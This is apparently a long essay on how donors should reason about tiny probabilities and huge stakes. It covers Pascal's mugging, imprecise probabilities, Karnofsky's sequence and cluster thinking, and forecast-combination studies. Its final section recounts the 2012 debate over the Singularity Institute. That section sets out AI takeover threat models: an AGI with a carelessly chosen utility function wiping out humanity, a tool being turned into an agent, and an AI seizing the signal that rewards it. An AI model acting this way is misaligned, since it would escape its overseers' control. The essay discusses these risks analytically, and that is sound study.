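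Russell then gives a reason to expect overestimates. People may be equally likely to misjudge a tiny probability by a factor of ten in either direction, but the upward errors are larger in absolute terms. For example, the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 × 10^−15, well above the middle value of 10^−15.

In a fuller model, Pascal's prior for what the evidence will really support is centred on 10^−16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates have an error of three orders of magnitude. Russell concludes that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, but these assumptions don't produce that result. The estimate gets 4/13 of the weight, so the median falls to about 10^−14.8, about 590 times below the estimate. But the remaining uncertainty is wide enough to make the mean about 1,540 times the median, so Pascal should multiply his estimate by about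 2.6. If the prior's standard deviation were one order of magnitude, he should divide the estimate by about 370. Planning for mistakes can therefore protect him from the mugger or make him slightly more willing to pay, depending on the prior.

Russell's characters concede that any discount that planning produces is finite, so a large enough offer still outweighs it. They hope that planning will be more useful to donors choosing between mosquito nets and machines that might help far more people, because nobody is raising the promised reward to overcome each discount. The dialogue supports Karnofsky's distinction between the probability that someone's evidence warrants and the figure they come up with. It doesn't support a general rule of discounting, because the correction depends on which mistakes a person tends to make and is sometimes upward.

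### When there may be no single probability

Soares's argument assumes that a rational person has one probability for each claim. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) challenges this. It considers whether, when comparing two outcomes, we must always judge one more likely or judge them exactly equally likely, or may sometimes suspend judgement. Philosophers often represent suspended judgement with imprecise probabilities, which use a range instead of a single figure.

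A donor may be unsure whether an AI charity's research will prevent a disaster or help cause one. Under some probabilities in the donor's range, the charity saves 10 million lives in expectation, and under others 2 million are lost. VillageReach would avert 730 deaths with the same money, which is better than the AI charity under some of these probabilities and worse under others. If one charity ranks above another only when it does better under every probability in the range, the donor can't rank these two. They aren't equally good, either. If they were, averting 731 deaths instead of 730 would put VillageReach ahead, but the donor still couldn't rank them.

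An ambiguity-averse donor would concentrate on the low end of the range and choose VillageReach. Suspending judgement doesn't favour VillageReach, and the same uncertainty may also apply to it. If saving a child has indirect effects on humanity's distant future, the donor may be equally unable to say whether those effects are good on balance. DiGiovanni warns that we might be clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future. In Karnofsky's framework, by contrast, the donor ignores a very vague model and relies on what charities usually achieve. A donor who accepts imprecise probabilities needs another reason to treat the familiar option as the default.

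Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. Suppose your probability that a certain team will win ranges from 10% to 80%. You are offered a bet that pays $15 if the team loses and costs you $10 if it wins. Its expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50, so you may decline it. You are then offered the reverse bet, which pays $15 if the team wins and costs you $10 if it loses. Its expected value ranges from −$7.50 to $10, so you may decline it too. But taking both would have gained you $5 whatever happened. A defender of imprecision can add a rule against declining both, but then declining the first bet makes the second compulsory, even though the first bet changes neither the second's possible payoffs nor your evidence about the team.

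A donor's values may also leave them unable to rank options, such as saving lives now and making future lives possible. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against many forms of incomparability, using two principles and modest further assumptions. First, a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Second, a gamble is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. If they are right, there is often a fact about which gamble is better even when there seems not to be. Their argument is about value, so it doesn't show that probabilities must be sharp, and the donor still has to work out which gamble is better.

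Even a range of probabilities assumes that the donor can list what might happen. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), study limited awareness, where people leave out possibilities that could affect the outcome. For example, someone choosing a career may compare pay, hours and prestige but never consider the thing that will matter most. Hammond (2026) considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can accurately model in full detail beforehand. He regards this limitation as more severe than an incorrect model or ordinary unawareness, which theorists usually handle by assuming one large set of possible states.

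This problem also affects Karnofsky's framework, because F_i is a distribution over the results a model would give after someone had added everything missing from it. If nobody has thought of the missing parts, a donor can't work out F_i by imagining them one at a time. The donor also can't assume that they cancel out just because he or she doesn't know which way they would move the result.

The donor can still look at how far similar estimates have moved when people revised them. Health programs provide many examples, including the major errors that GiveWell found in published aid figures in 2011. For charities that try to prevent extinction, the donor can see how often researchers have changed their estimates, but can't check whether the changes made them more accurate.

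## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Donors who can't identify what is missing from an estimate can still limit how much the estimate affects their decision. Karnofsky's 2014 essay for GiveWell is mostly about how people do this in practice. He compared two ways of deciding, which he called sequence thinking and cluster thinking, and people working on AI risk still use these terms.

People who use sequence thinking rely on a single model. They break the decision into questions, make their best guess at each answer, and accept the conclusion that follows from all the guesses. People who use cluster thinking look at the decision from several perspectives, note which choice each one supports, and weigh the results against each other. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude pattern, such as "plans like this have usually gone badly".

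Karnofsky gave the simple example of predicting who will win a baseball game. A team is likely to win if it wins more than half its games, its opponent loses more than half, its starting pitcher has a winning record and it is playing at home. These are four outside views, which are judgements based on track records or similar cases, without the details of this game. A sequence thinker might instead estimate how each batter will do against each pitcher and add up the runs.

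Cluster thinkers also cap the weight they give an uncertain perspective, however high the stakes it implies, which Karnofsky called sandboxing. If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if the figure were 10. A sequence thinker may lower the figure, but the lower figure can still outweigh everything else.

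Many cluster thinkers also practise what he called regression to normality. The stranger an argument's practical conclusion is, the stronger the support they want before they act on it. One way to do this is to add to the list the perspective that conventional wisdom is right and normal behaviour is good. Unlike sandboxing, which applies to any shaky argument, even one for doing something ordinary, regression to normality applies only to strange conclusions.

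Both styles can include expected-value calculations, so the distinction is not between calculation and intuition. Karnofsky saw each as a rough substitute for an ideal way of reasoning that is too hard to carry out.

### Vaccination and space colonization

His main example has two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The other does basic research to improve the odds that humanity will eventually colonize space. A sequence thinker starts with the lives that each saves per dollar. For the space charity, this is the improvement in the odds, multiplied by the value of colonization in lives and divided by the charity's budget. The sequence thinker then lowers both estimates:

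| Reason for the discount | Vaccination | Space colonization |
|---|---|---|
| Costs may be higher, or evidence weaker, than they look | 50% | |
| The calculation is speculative | | 95% |
| The organisation may not be competent | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to favour the vaccination charity | | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccination charity have a better record | | 95% |
| Share of the raw estimate that remains | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

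The discounts multiply, so the space charity keeps 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 of its raw estimate. It still ranks higher if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's.

Karnofsky left the raw estimates as letters, but a 2,000-fold lead is easy to reach. Suppose the vaccination charity's raw cost is $1,000 per life saved, which the discounts raise to $4,000. Suppose the space charity spends $1 million a year and raises the odds of colonization by one in a billion, and the donor values colonization as highly as saving 10^16 lives. The expected benefit is then equivalent to saving 10 million lives, at 10 cents a life. The discounts raise this cost to $800, which is still five times lower than the vaccination charity's. If the donor values colonization at 10^20 lives, the discounted cost is 8 cents a life, which is 50,000 times lower.

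With the lower value, one more discount of 95% would raise the space charity's cost to $16,000 a life, making vaccination the better choice. The choice therefore depends on both the one-in-a-billion guess and how many discounts the donor happens to think of.

A cluster thinker can start from the same facts and choose vaccination. The calculation for vaccination gives a low cost per life and is unlikely to be badly wrong, so the donor gives it a lot of weight. The space charity still has the higher estimate after all the discounts, which counts somewhat in its favor, but the donor has little confidence in that estimate and limits its weight. The donor is fairly confident that the vaccination charity is better run, that experts prefer it, and that charities of its kind have done better in the past.

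Karnofsky didn't use scores here, but they make the difference easier to see. Suppose a robust perspective can earn a charity up to 3 points and a very uncertain one up to 1. Vaccination might get 3 points for its cost per life, 2 for expert opinion, 2 for its track record and 1 for its management. It leads the space charity 8 to 1, and would still do so if colonization turned out to be worth 10^20 lives. In the sequence-style calculation, expert opinion and track record together only divided the space charity's estimate by 100, so the higher value of colonization easily outweighs them.

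Karnofsky admitted that the results of cluster thinking can look strange. A cluster thinker might give the same weight to one charity being better run as to the other having a goal 200 billion times as important, depending on how robust each claim is. The cluster thinker also ends up with no particular view of how likely colonization is or how much it would be worth.

When an expected-value calculation is robust enough, as in much engineering, it outweighs every outside view and the two styles agree. Real decisions usually mix them. Karnofsky's example of an organisation close to pure sequence thinking was the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of helping the world by their benefits and costs. Ben Todd objected in a comment on the essay that a panel of leading economists sets the final ranking and often departs from the calculated order. Karnofsky replied that almost all of the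 project's published reasoning concerned the calculations.

### Why decide by clusters

Karnofsky argued that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguished from more accurate beliefs. He defended it in the style of cluster thinking, with several loosely related arguments.

One weakness of sequence thinking is that a missing or badly estimated step can greatly distort the result. Hanson listed ten propositions that together imply that people should sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology will revive them. He gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%. If each is 65% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If one of them should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about one in five million. A cluster thinker who gets one of ten perspectives that badly wrong gets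 only one of ten verdicts wrong.

Karnofsky thought such mistakes usually make an unusual plan look too good. Forgetting a condition for success does this, because including the condition can only lower the estimated odds. But people also forget benefits and other routes to the same result, so the mistakes don't always favor the plan. They plausibly do when someone built the chain because the plan appealed to them.

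Karnofsky also considered people whose judgement is obviously impaired, such as a drunk person who has thought of a reason why jumping from a height would have a very high expected value. They could discount the estimate because they're drunk, but they would be choosing the discount while drunk. A firm limit on what a strange argument can make them do is safer, because it works whatever the argument is. Karnofsky conceded that the comparison fits less well the more someone trusts their own reasoning. But he thought that people easily overrate their rationality, especially if they judge it by how well they argue rather than by how often they achieve their goals.

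The same limit makes it harder to justify harming people now for the sake of a distant goal. Karnofsky thought that some violent fanatics had used sequence thinking, letting one overriding aim, such as a Marxist revolution, outweigh every other principle. In his view, the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends has to be, and a large claimed benefit can't make up for a weak case. He noted that cluster thinking doesn't fully prevent such harm, because a fanatic can be wrongly confident that a theory is robust, and regression to normality can lead people to go along with terrible practices that their society accepts.

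Another argument is about effects that nobody has listed, which Karnofsky expected to make up most of a donation's impact. A sequence thinker has no obvious way to include them, but Karnofsky thought that outside views often predict whether they will be good or bad. Expert opinion often points the same way as arguments one hasn't yet heard, and following common-sense morality often seems to have good results that nobody foresaw. The evidence for this comes from cases in which people eventually saw what happened, so it doesn't show that the same guides work for effects on the distant future.

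He compared unfamiliar subjects to efficient markets. An amateur with a persuasive theory about a share price should assume it has no value, however large the potential profit, because professionals have probably already thought of it. Someone who knows more than most people about a subject has less reason to defer.

Finally, he thought that sequence thinkers settle too early. The numbers that dominate their models, such as the value of colonizing space, are often the hardest to learn more about, so sequence thinkers keep debating those numbers. A cluster thinker sees most uncertain decisions as closely balanced and can make progress by resolving any of several doubts. Beckstead added that when two credible perspectives disagree, there is probably something to learn about at least one of them.

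### What sequence thinking is for

Karnofsky nevertheless believed that the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. He often felt that effective altruists regressed too little to normality and that most other people regressed far too much. Someone who always defers to experts and convention will rarely discover when those are wrong, while a chain of reasoning can lead to any conclusion.

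He had himself at first resisted the ideas that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones and that letting workers move between countries could bring large gains. He had also resisted the views of people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. All of these seemed to him to rest on naive chains of logic. He later came to regard them as extremely important, after learning that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had assumed. This points to a weakness in sandboxing, which is that newcomers to a subject can't easily tell how much work lies behind an argument and so may set its limit too low.

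Another advantage of sequence thinking is that other people can check it, which Karnofsky had also acknowledged about formulas in 2011. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses had probably helped more by making its staff clarify and debate their views than by identifying the better charities.

He associated the two styles with different ways of learning. People who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it deeply. People who rely on cluster thinking tend to have reasonable opinions early on, but these improve less with further study. Deep understanding matters most in radically unfamiliar situations, where there are few similar cases to consult.

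Putting everything into one calculation also helps against scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a problem that affects a thousand people as one that affects a million. Karnofsky was less sure that it protects people from other biases. Guessing the value of colonizing space still requires intuition, and he saw no reason to trust that intuition more than one about the whole decision.

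His solution was to use sequence thinking for exploring, reflecting and debating, and cluster thinking for the final choice. At GiveWell, this meant working hard on estimates of the cost per life saved and then giving them limited weight in the recommendations.

He made an exception for promising new ideas, which he thought were usually flawed but often contained an important insight. Backing such an idea can be worthwhile even if cluster thinking suggests it's wrong, provided the support helps people test and improve it and doesn't get in the way of better bets. GiveWell's earliest recommendations relied on cost-per-life figures that proved too optimistic. He thought following those recommendations was still worthwhile, partly because donors who did so openly helped GiveWell grow and improve. On this view, a large funder can reasonably support several causes at once, even if the assumptions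 that favour one contradict those that favour another.

The division of labour also affects how to persuade a cluster thinker. A cluster thinker may already agree that an argument has no visible flaw and still give it little weight, so it helps more to support the argument's weakest figures and to find unrelated reasons for the same conclusion. Karnofsky took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously once he knew that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, that people he respected mostly agreed, and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox. Together these facts make the conclusion less likely to change, even though none of them is a reply to a specific objection.

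### What studies of forecasting found

One of Karnofsky's arguments was that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics combine several models and don't let any one dominate. In such a system, he wrote, a component that differed from the others by a factor of 10^10 would probably contain a coding error. He cited the election forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who contrasts "foxes", who draw on many ideas, with "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

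There is good evidence that combining forecasts helps. In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) collected 30 comparisons between an equally weighted average of several forecasts and the typical forecast in the group. The subjects included hog prices, housing starts and the survival of intensive-care patients. Averaging reduced the error every time, by 3% to 24%, with a mean of 12.5%. In M4, a later forecasting competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018).

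Shared errors limit the gain, as they do in Karnofsky's framework. In one study that Armstrong describes, nine analysts forecast the earnings of 213 companies, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.92. Combining the forecasts, typically five per company, reduced the error only from 24.7% to 22.7%.

Armstrong also expected combining forecasts to be especially useful at long range, which would make it more relevant to distant dangers, but his evidence is mixed. In one set of monthly data, averaging two forecasts cut the error by 4.1% at nine months and by 10.1% at eighteen. In a study of company earnings, combining cut the error by 15% one quarter ahead (from 14.8% to 12.6%) and by 12% four quarters ahead (from 36.8% to 32.3%), though the second drop was larger in percentage points. For a group of consumer products, the reduction was about 16% at both one year and five.

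The findings about weights are less encouraging for cluster thinking. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and concluded that simple averages are hard to beat. Sophisticated weights should do better in theory but often do worse in practice, a problem forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. A cluster thinker weights each perspective by judging how robust it is, and people tend to set weights poorly by judgement unless they can see how accurate their sources have been.

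In earlier studies, people who combined forecasts by judgement did worse than a simple average, but nobody told them the outcomes. When Fischer and Harvey did so in *Combining forecasts*, people learned to weight the forecasts sensibly but still did not significantly beat the average, because their judgements varied at random. According to Armstrong, judgement did beat equal weights when people had good feedback about the accuracy of each source. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises forecasters to average judgemental and statistical forecasts instead of combining them by judgement.

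A donor who weighs perspectives on AI risk gets no such feedback. This suggests keeping the weights simple and changing them only for reasons that others can examine.

The forecasting method closest to sandboxing is the winsorized mean, which replaces the most extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones before averaging. If five forecasts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000,000, the ordinary mean is 200,002. Winsorizing changes the 1 to a 2 and the 1,000,000 to a 4, which gives a mean of 3. Wang and colleagues cite research that found both this method and dropping the extremes attractive, particularly when forecasts vary a lot. The benefits seem modest. Armstrong cites a study of 16 economists in which the median forecast's error was about 4.8% lower than the mean forecast's, and other studies have found no difference or found the mean better.

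These results support using several models and, to some extent, limiting the influence of extreme ones. But forecasters combine predictions, while cluster thinkers combine conclusions about what to do, and only combining conclusions produces sandboxing.

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a $10,000 donation to an AI charity will prevent human extinction. Nine say one in a trillion and one says one in a million. The mean is about one in ten million, while the median and the winsorized mean are both one in a trillion. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the donation saves a billion lives in expectation using the mean and 10,000 using the median. VillageReach would avert about 18 deaths with the same money. Even when the donor uses the median to limit the influence of the highest estimate, the AI charity saves more than 500 times as many lives in expectation, because the donor still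 multiplies the probability by 10^16 lives.

To get Karnofsky's result, the donor has to limit the calculation's influence after that multiplication. The forecasting studies don't test this limit, because their components rarely differed by more than a modest factor and no single outcome mattered a billion times more than the rest. Karnofsky's case for the limit therefore has to rest on his other arguments, such as impaired judgement, or on the mathematics of shrinkage.

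### Objections from readers

Several readers questioned the method in the comments on GiveWell's post, including Helen Toner, who worried that it could hide rationalization. Karnofsky had written that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give one unconvincing reason for a view because they can't list all the others that support it. Toner pointed out that people who are rationalizing do much the same. When someone refutes their reason, they give another, whether or not it had anything to do with how they reached their conclusion.

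Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart and said he often made mistakes in both directions. Until he knew more, he gave such a person's view intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who seemed credible for other reasons.

Beckstead was at least as worried about his own rationalizing. If he has ten arguments and a critic refutes one, he can say that nine remain, and few critics have the patience to go through them all. He suggested re-examining the other arguments whenever one is badly weakened. This is sensible, because if he believed one only because it suited him, he may have believed the rest for the same reason. In forecasting, Armstrong recommends setting the weights before looking at the forecasts when emotions are likely to affect the weighting. It would also help a donor to write down which perspectives will count, and roughly how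 much, before learning which charity each one favours.

Shulman thought that the enormous gaps between causes often come from uneven comparisons rather than from sequence thinking itself. An analyst may assume that one cause can use political campaigns, which can achieve a lot per dollar, but that another can only pay for direct services. Or the analyst may count effects on future generations for one cause but not the other. He advised making the maximal case for every cause first. He expected that the best options would then no longer differ by ten orders of magnitude, though some might turn out to do harm. He thought people could then use more particular evidence to choose among them.

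In the vaccination example, this means counting flow-through effects, which limit the space charity's lead just as they limited the AI charity's. But if $1 million of vaccinations improves the odds of colonization only a millionth as much as the same spending on research, the space charity's raw lead can still approach a million, far above the 2,000 it needs to win. Karnofsky agreed that the advice would narrow the gaps but thought it was hard to say by how much, because guesses about these indirect effects can outweigh everything else in the estimate. He added that cluster thinking had made him doubt claims of huge differences before he knew about flow-through effects. He saw this as an advantage of the method, because it lets people reach reasonable conclusions without having to get as many things right.

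Robert Wiblin criticized the limit itself. In his example, people think the solar system is all there is. A donor compares a charity that promotes space colonization with one that helps people but has no expected effect on colonization. The space charity gets the top score of 5 for its possible impact but loses overall. Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe 10^22 times larger than anyone had thought. The space charity already had the top score, so the donor's decision doesn't change.

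Karnofsky replied that this might well be the right response, even for someone who wants to maximise expected value. That depends on why the space charity's score had a limit. If the donor had no idea whether the charity could affect colonization, learning the size of the universe doesn't help answer that question, so the decision can reasonably stay the same. But if the donor had good evidence that the charity improves the odds of colonization, the score was limited only because the scale stops at 5. The discovery should then change the decision, because there is solid evidence for both the value of colonization and the charity's effect on its odds.

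Wiblin also suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but worsens the average one. He conjectured that it fails less often, but that its failures come in the cases that matter most. Suppose someone faces 99 decisions worth one unit of good each and one worth 1,000. Getting all the ordinary decisions right and the big one wrong gains 99 units, while getting half of the ordinary ones wrong and the big one right gains about 1,050.

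Karnofsky disagreed. He had chosen cases like the drunk on the ledge because acting on the argument there is clearly irrational, not just a bet that usually fails. Wiblin's conjecture depends on how often arguments for enormous stakes are wrong and how much people lose by following them. If each real opportunity worth 1,000 units came with 2,000 false ones that lost a unit each, a person who acted on all of them would have a net loss of 1,000 units. Neither man had a count of real and false opportunities. Wiblin accepted that relying on sequence thinking alone leaves people open to Pascal's mugging and fanaticism, but he still wanted more of it because he worried most about people ignoring scale.

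Beckstead's other objections led Karnofsky to refine the rule. In the essay he had described the cluster thinker as comparing "certainty-weighted" factors, which suggests that only certainty counts. Suppose refusing to do something would be odd, rude and against company policy, but you can imagine a way it would cause a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead wanted a method that lets you refuse in this case, because the possible meltdown matters far more than the three reasons for going ahead, which are certain but trivial.

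Beckstead also imagined a donor who judges charities by the quality of their program, the quality of the organisation, how much more money they can use, and how well they monitor their results. On a scale of 1 to 5, a very well-run opera charity might score 1, 5, 5 and 5, totalling 16. A vaccination charity that scores 5 for its program and 3 on each of the others gets only 14. He worried that cluster thinking would make the opera charity look more competitive than it should.

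Karnofsky answered that certainty limits the weight of a perspective but does not set it. An extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little. A moderately certain one can matter a lot if it implies that something is very important, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly. One way to write this is to give each perspective either the importance it claims or the limit that its certainty allows, whichever is smaller:

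weight = min(importance claimed, limit set by certainty)

The limit might be, for example, 2 for extremely uncertain arguments and 100 for moderately certain ones, with no limit for highly certain ones. It is highly certain that vaccinating children does far more good than staging operas, so that difference might count for 1,000 points, while the opera charity's better management counts for a few. The rule handles this case well, although Karnofsky could imagine preferring a particular opera charity to a particular vaccination charity.

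The meltdown is harder. The oddness, the rudeness and the breach of policy might count for 1 each, or 3 in all. If the meltdown is something you have only imagined, it is subject to the limit of 2 and you go ahead. If an engineer can describe a plausible way for it to happen, the limit rises to 100 and you refuse. Many people would want to refuse in both cases, because refusing costs so little. (A cluster thinker could also point out that stopping to check is normal behaviour around a nuclear reactor.)

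Karnofsky didn't say where the limits should be or how to tell an extremely uncertain argument from a moderately certain one, so anyone applying the rule has to judge both.

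## The case against the Singularity Institute and what followed

In May 2012, two years before he wrote about cluster thinking, Karnofsky judged a charity from several angles in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he published on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. He explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and he advised donors who cared about its mission to withhold their money. He thought the institute was wrong about how to make AI safe, he doubted that it was a capable organisation, and he rejected the claim that it deserved support no matter how small its chance of success. Only part of his argument depends on shrinking estimates toward a prior.

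In August 2010, he had set out two tests for existential-risk charities in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* post. A charity had to improve humanity's chances by more than everyday good works, which also help by adding to the resources and skills that people can use against any danger. Its effect also had to be large enough that supporting it didn't amount to paying Pascal's mugger. He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any passed. But he also said that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment.

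In February 2011, Karnofsky discussed his doubts with the institute's staff. According to his interview notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute spent about $500,000 a year and took in somewhat more, and the staff had no immediate plans that needed more money. Karnofsky agreed with them that an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. His intuition was that their work wouldn't help prevent this, but he gave that intuition hardly any weight because he knew so little about AI. Over the next year he talked to many of the institute's supporters, and by 2012 he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings.

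### The plan for a Friendly AI

Karnofsky summarised the institute's argument as follows. In the next 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to get the highest score it can. People won't be able to stop it. Since most utility functions leave out nearly everything that humans value, an AGI with a carelessly chosen one would in effect wipe out humanity. Somebody therefore has to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" utility function.

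Karnofsky objected that a Friendly AGI would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute had a formal argument that the AGI's goals were safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving systems secure and still find that a proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. The programmers might also choose goals that turn out to be terrible, or give the machine good goals but a false picture of the world. In Karnofsky's experience, complex plans usually fail if nobody can try them out and correct them.

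Karnofsky thought an AGI would be safer if it were built as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent calculates the best action in the same way and then carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually build the part that calculates without the part that acts. People could then inspect a tool's reasoning, test it safely, and perhaps use it to work out how to design a safe agent. The institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent.

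Karnofsky had already defended this idea at length in 2011, in a published email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn replied that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asks the tool what to do and then does it. His example was a program that asked which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that this was probably possible, but he expected people not to connect such a program until they were very confident that it was safe. He added in 2012 that anyone reckless enough to do so to gain power would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures rather than theory.

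His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to go a particular way. Specialised AI systems might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that some of the work was like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

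Discounting for these two 90% figures does little to change the conclusion when the stakes are enormous. The donor who gives $400,000 over a lifetime expects to save 10 million lives, assuming a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk and 10^16 future people. If that estimate didn't already allow for either objection, a 90% chance that the theory is irrelevant cuts it to 1 million lives, and a 90% chance that a relevant theory still fails cuts it to 100,000. This is still about 140 times the 730 deaths that VillageReach would avert. As discounts, the objections would change the donor's mind only if combined with shrinkage or some other limit on rough estimates.

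The tool argument can make the donation's expected value negative without any shrinkage. Karnofsky believed that the institute was encouraging people to build agents, and that its work would therefore raise the risk of extinction if it had any effect on that risk. Suppose the donation has one chance in a billion of preventing extinction and two chances in a billion of causing it. The donor should then expect to lose 10 million lives, and the expected loss grows with the number of future lives at stake. But the argument eliminates the expected benefit only if harm is at least as likely as help. If the donation had one chance in a billion of being decisive, and a decisive donation had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of hurting, the donor would still expect to save 2 million lives. Karnofsky conceded that he had no tight case that the work was worthless or harmful, but he thought the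 institute's own arguments were too vague for anyone to make one.

### The organisation

Karnofsky said he had to judge the institute's staff because the institute wasn't repeating anything that had worked before. He looked for evidence that an outsider could check and found little.

- The institute wanted to raise awareness of AI risk, but after reading most of what it had published he had not seen a clear answer to his three objections.
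- It had few impressive endorsements. Supporters mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky could find no statement in which either agreed with its specific views, and what he had heard them say suggested that they didn't.
- It avoided tests that it might fail. He had suggested developing harmless products such as translation software, which would have brought in money and prestige. The staff had answered in 2011 that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous.
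- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, without the achievements he would expect to follow.
- It spent much of its time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books instead of AI.
- In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, which was 22% of that year's budget of $541,080.

He also gave reasons for optimism. He liked the staff's sincerity, and he thought the new leadership, with Muehlhauser as executive director, was more open and more willing to test itself.

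A donor who multiplies by 10^16 future lives can dismiss this list as well, since even a badly run charity may achieve a hundredth of its promised effect. Karnofsky suggested that such donors save their money for work on existential risk by putting it in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity until the donor recommends where it should go. The stakes are then the same for both options, so they cancel out. If there is an even chance that a group three times as effective will appear within a few years, and the donor otherwise gives to the institute after all, waiting does twice as much good on average. This argument doesn't depend on a prior about charities in general, but the donor does need to believe that a better group may appear and that the work can wait.

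Shrinkage is more relevant to Karnofsky's remark about survivorship bias. People estimating what a new organisation will achieve tend to think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones. A fair prior would include all the groups that accomplished nothing. For that reason, he would have been extremely wary of funding an organisation that seemed poorly suited to its task, even if he had fully believed in its mission and known of no other group pursuing it.

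Some donors accepted the criticisms and still wanted to give. Supporters had often told Karnofsky that the goal was so important that the institute would be a good investment even with weak arguments, imperfect staff and a tiny chance of success. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging and referred readers to his 2011 argument about GiveWell's treatment of rough estimates. His reply to these donors depends entirely on shrinkage, or on something that does the same job. Without it, they can treat nearly every other criticism as a reason to lower their estimate of the donation's value and still decide to give.

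### The replies of 2012

Muehlhauser read a draft of the post, and Karnofsky printed his reaction at the top. Muehlhauser generally thought that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never explained in clear writing. Karnofsky took this admission as a significant point in the institute's favour.

Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that designing a safe tool takes the same rare skill as designing a safe agent, which is foreseeing from a design's mathematics what the machine will do in the real world. An expert with this skill might notice, for example, that a proposed AI would seize control of the signal that rewards it. He argued that designing a tool doesn't make such mistakes much easier to avoid. He compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who uses machine learning to sell oranges couldn't do the same for a banana company. Another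 commenter said that a tool built to predict accurately could go wrong by picking predictions that come true because people hear them.

Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to fault the institute for not having already answered this objection. Nearly everyone who considered the problem had a solution that seemed obvious to them, and the solutions were all different. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, and others proposed particular goals that would supposedly make an AI safe. The leading textbook on AI gave three and a half pages to Friendly AI and AI risk without mentioning tools.

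Muehlhauser added that building tools doesn't remove the danger from other people's agents. If six careful teams build tools, a seventh can still build an agent, and has an incentive to because agents are more powerful. A system administrator in the comments described a small-scale version of this: he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act without asking him. This is a better account of how software develops than Karnofsky's expectation that people would hold back, although nobody in the argument had evidence about a machine nearly as capable as an AGI.

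Muehlhauser accepted that a Friendly AI would be very hard to build, but thought that without one humanity would almost certainly get an Unfriendly one, which would be worse. On this view, a 10% chance of a good outcome is a reason to do the work, and Karnofsky's 90% figure counts against the institute only if a safer approach exists. Karnofsky answered that one might exist, even if it wasn't the tool approach and nobody had thought of it yet.

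Muehlhauser answered the charge that the institute's scenario was too specific with a simpler argument. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, that research now can improve the odds that they will, and that few people are doing this research. None of this requires a sudden jump to AGI or a machine that rewrites its own code. The institute wanted to gather experts who could also judge which research would still be useful later.

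This made the institute's case more robust, but Karnofsky noticed that a group willing to do whatever reduces the risk from AI gives donors much less to check than one with a narrow mission, such as developing a theory of safe goals, which can promise particular results and answer for them. Donors to the broader group therefore need more confidence in its staff. Karnofsky had read the institute's main achievements, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and a popular *Harry Potter* story, and had attended its conferences. He enjoyed them but didn't find them sufficient for that confidence.

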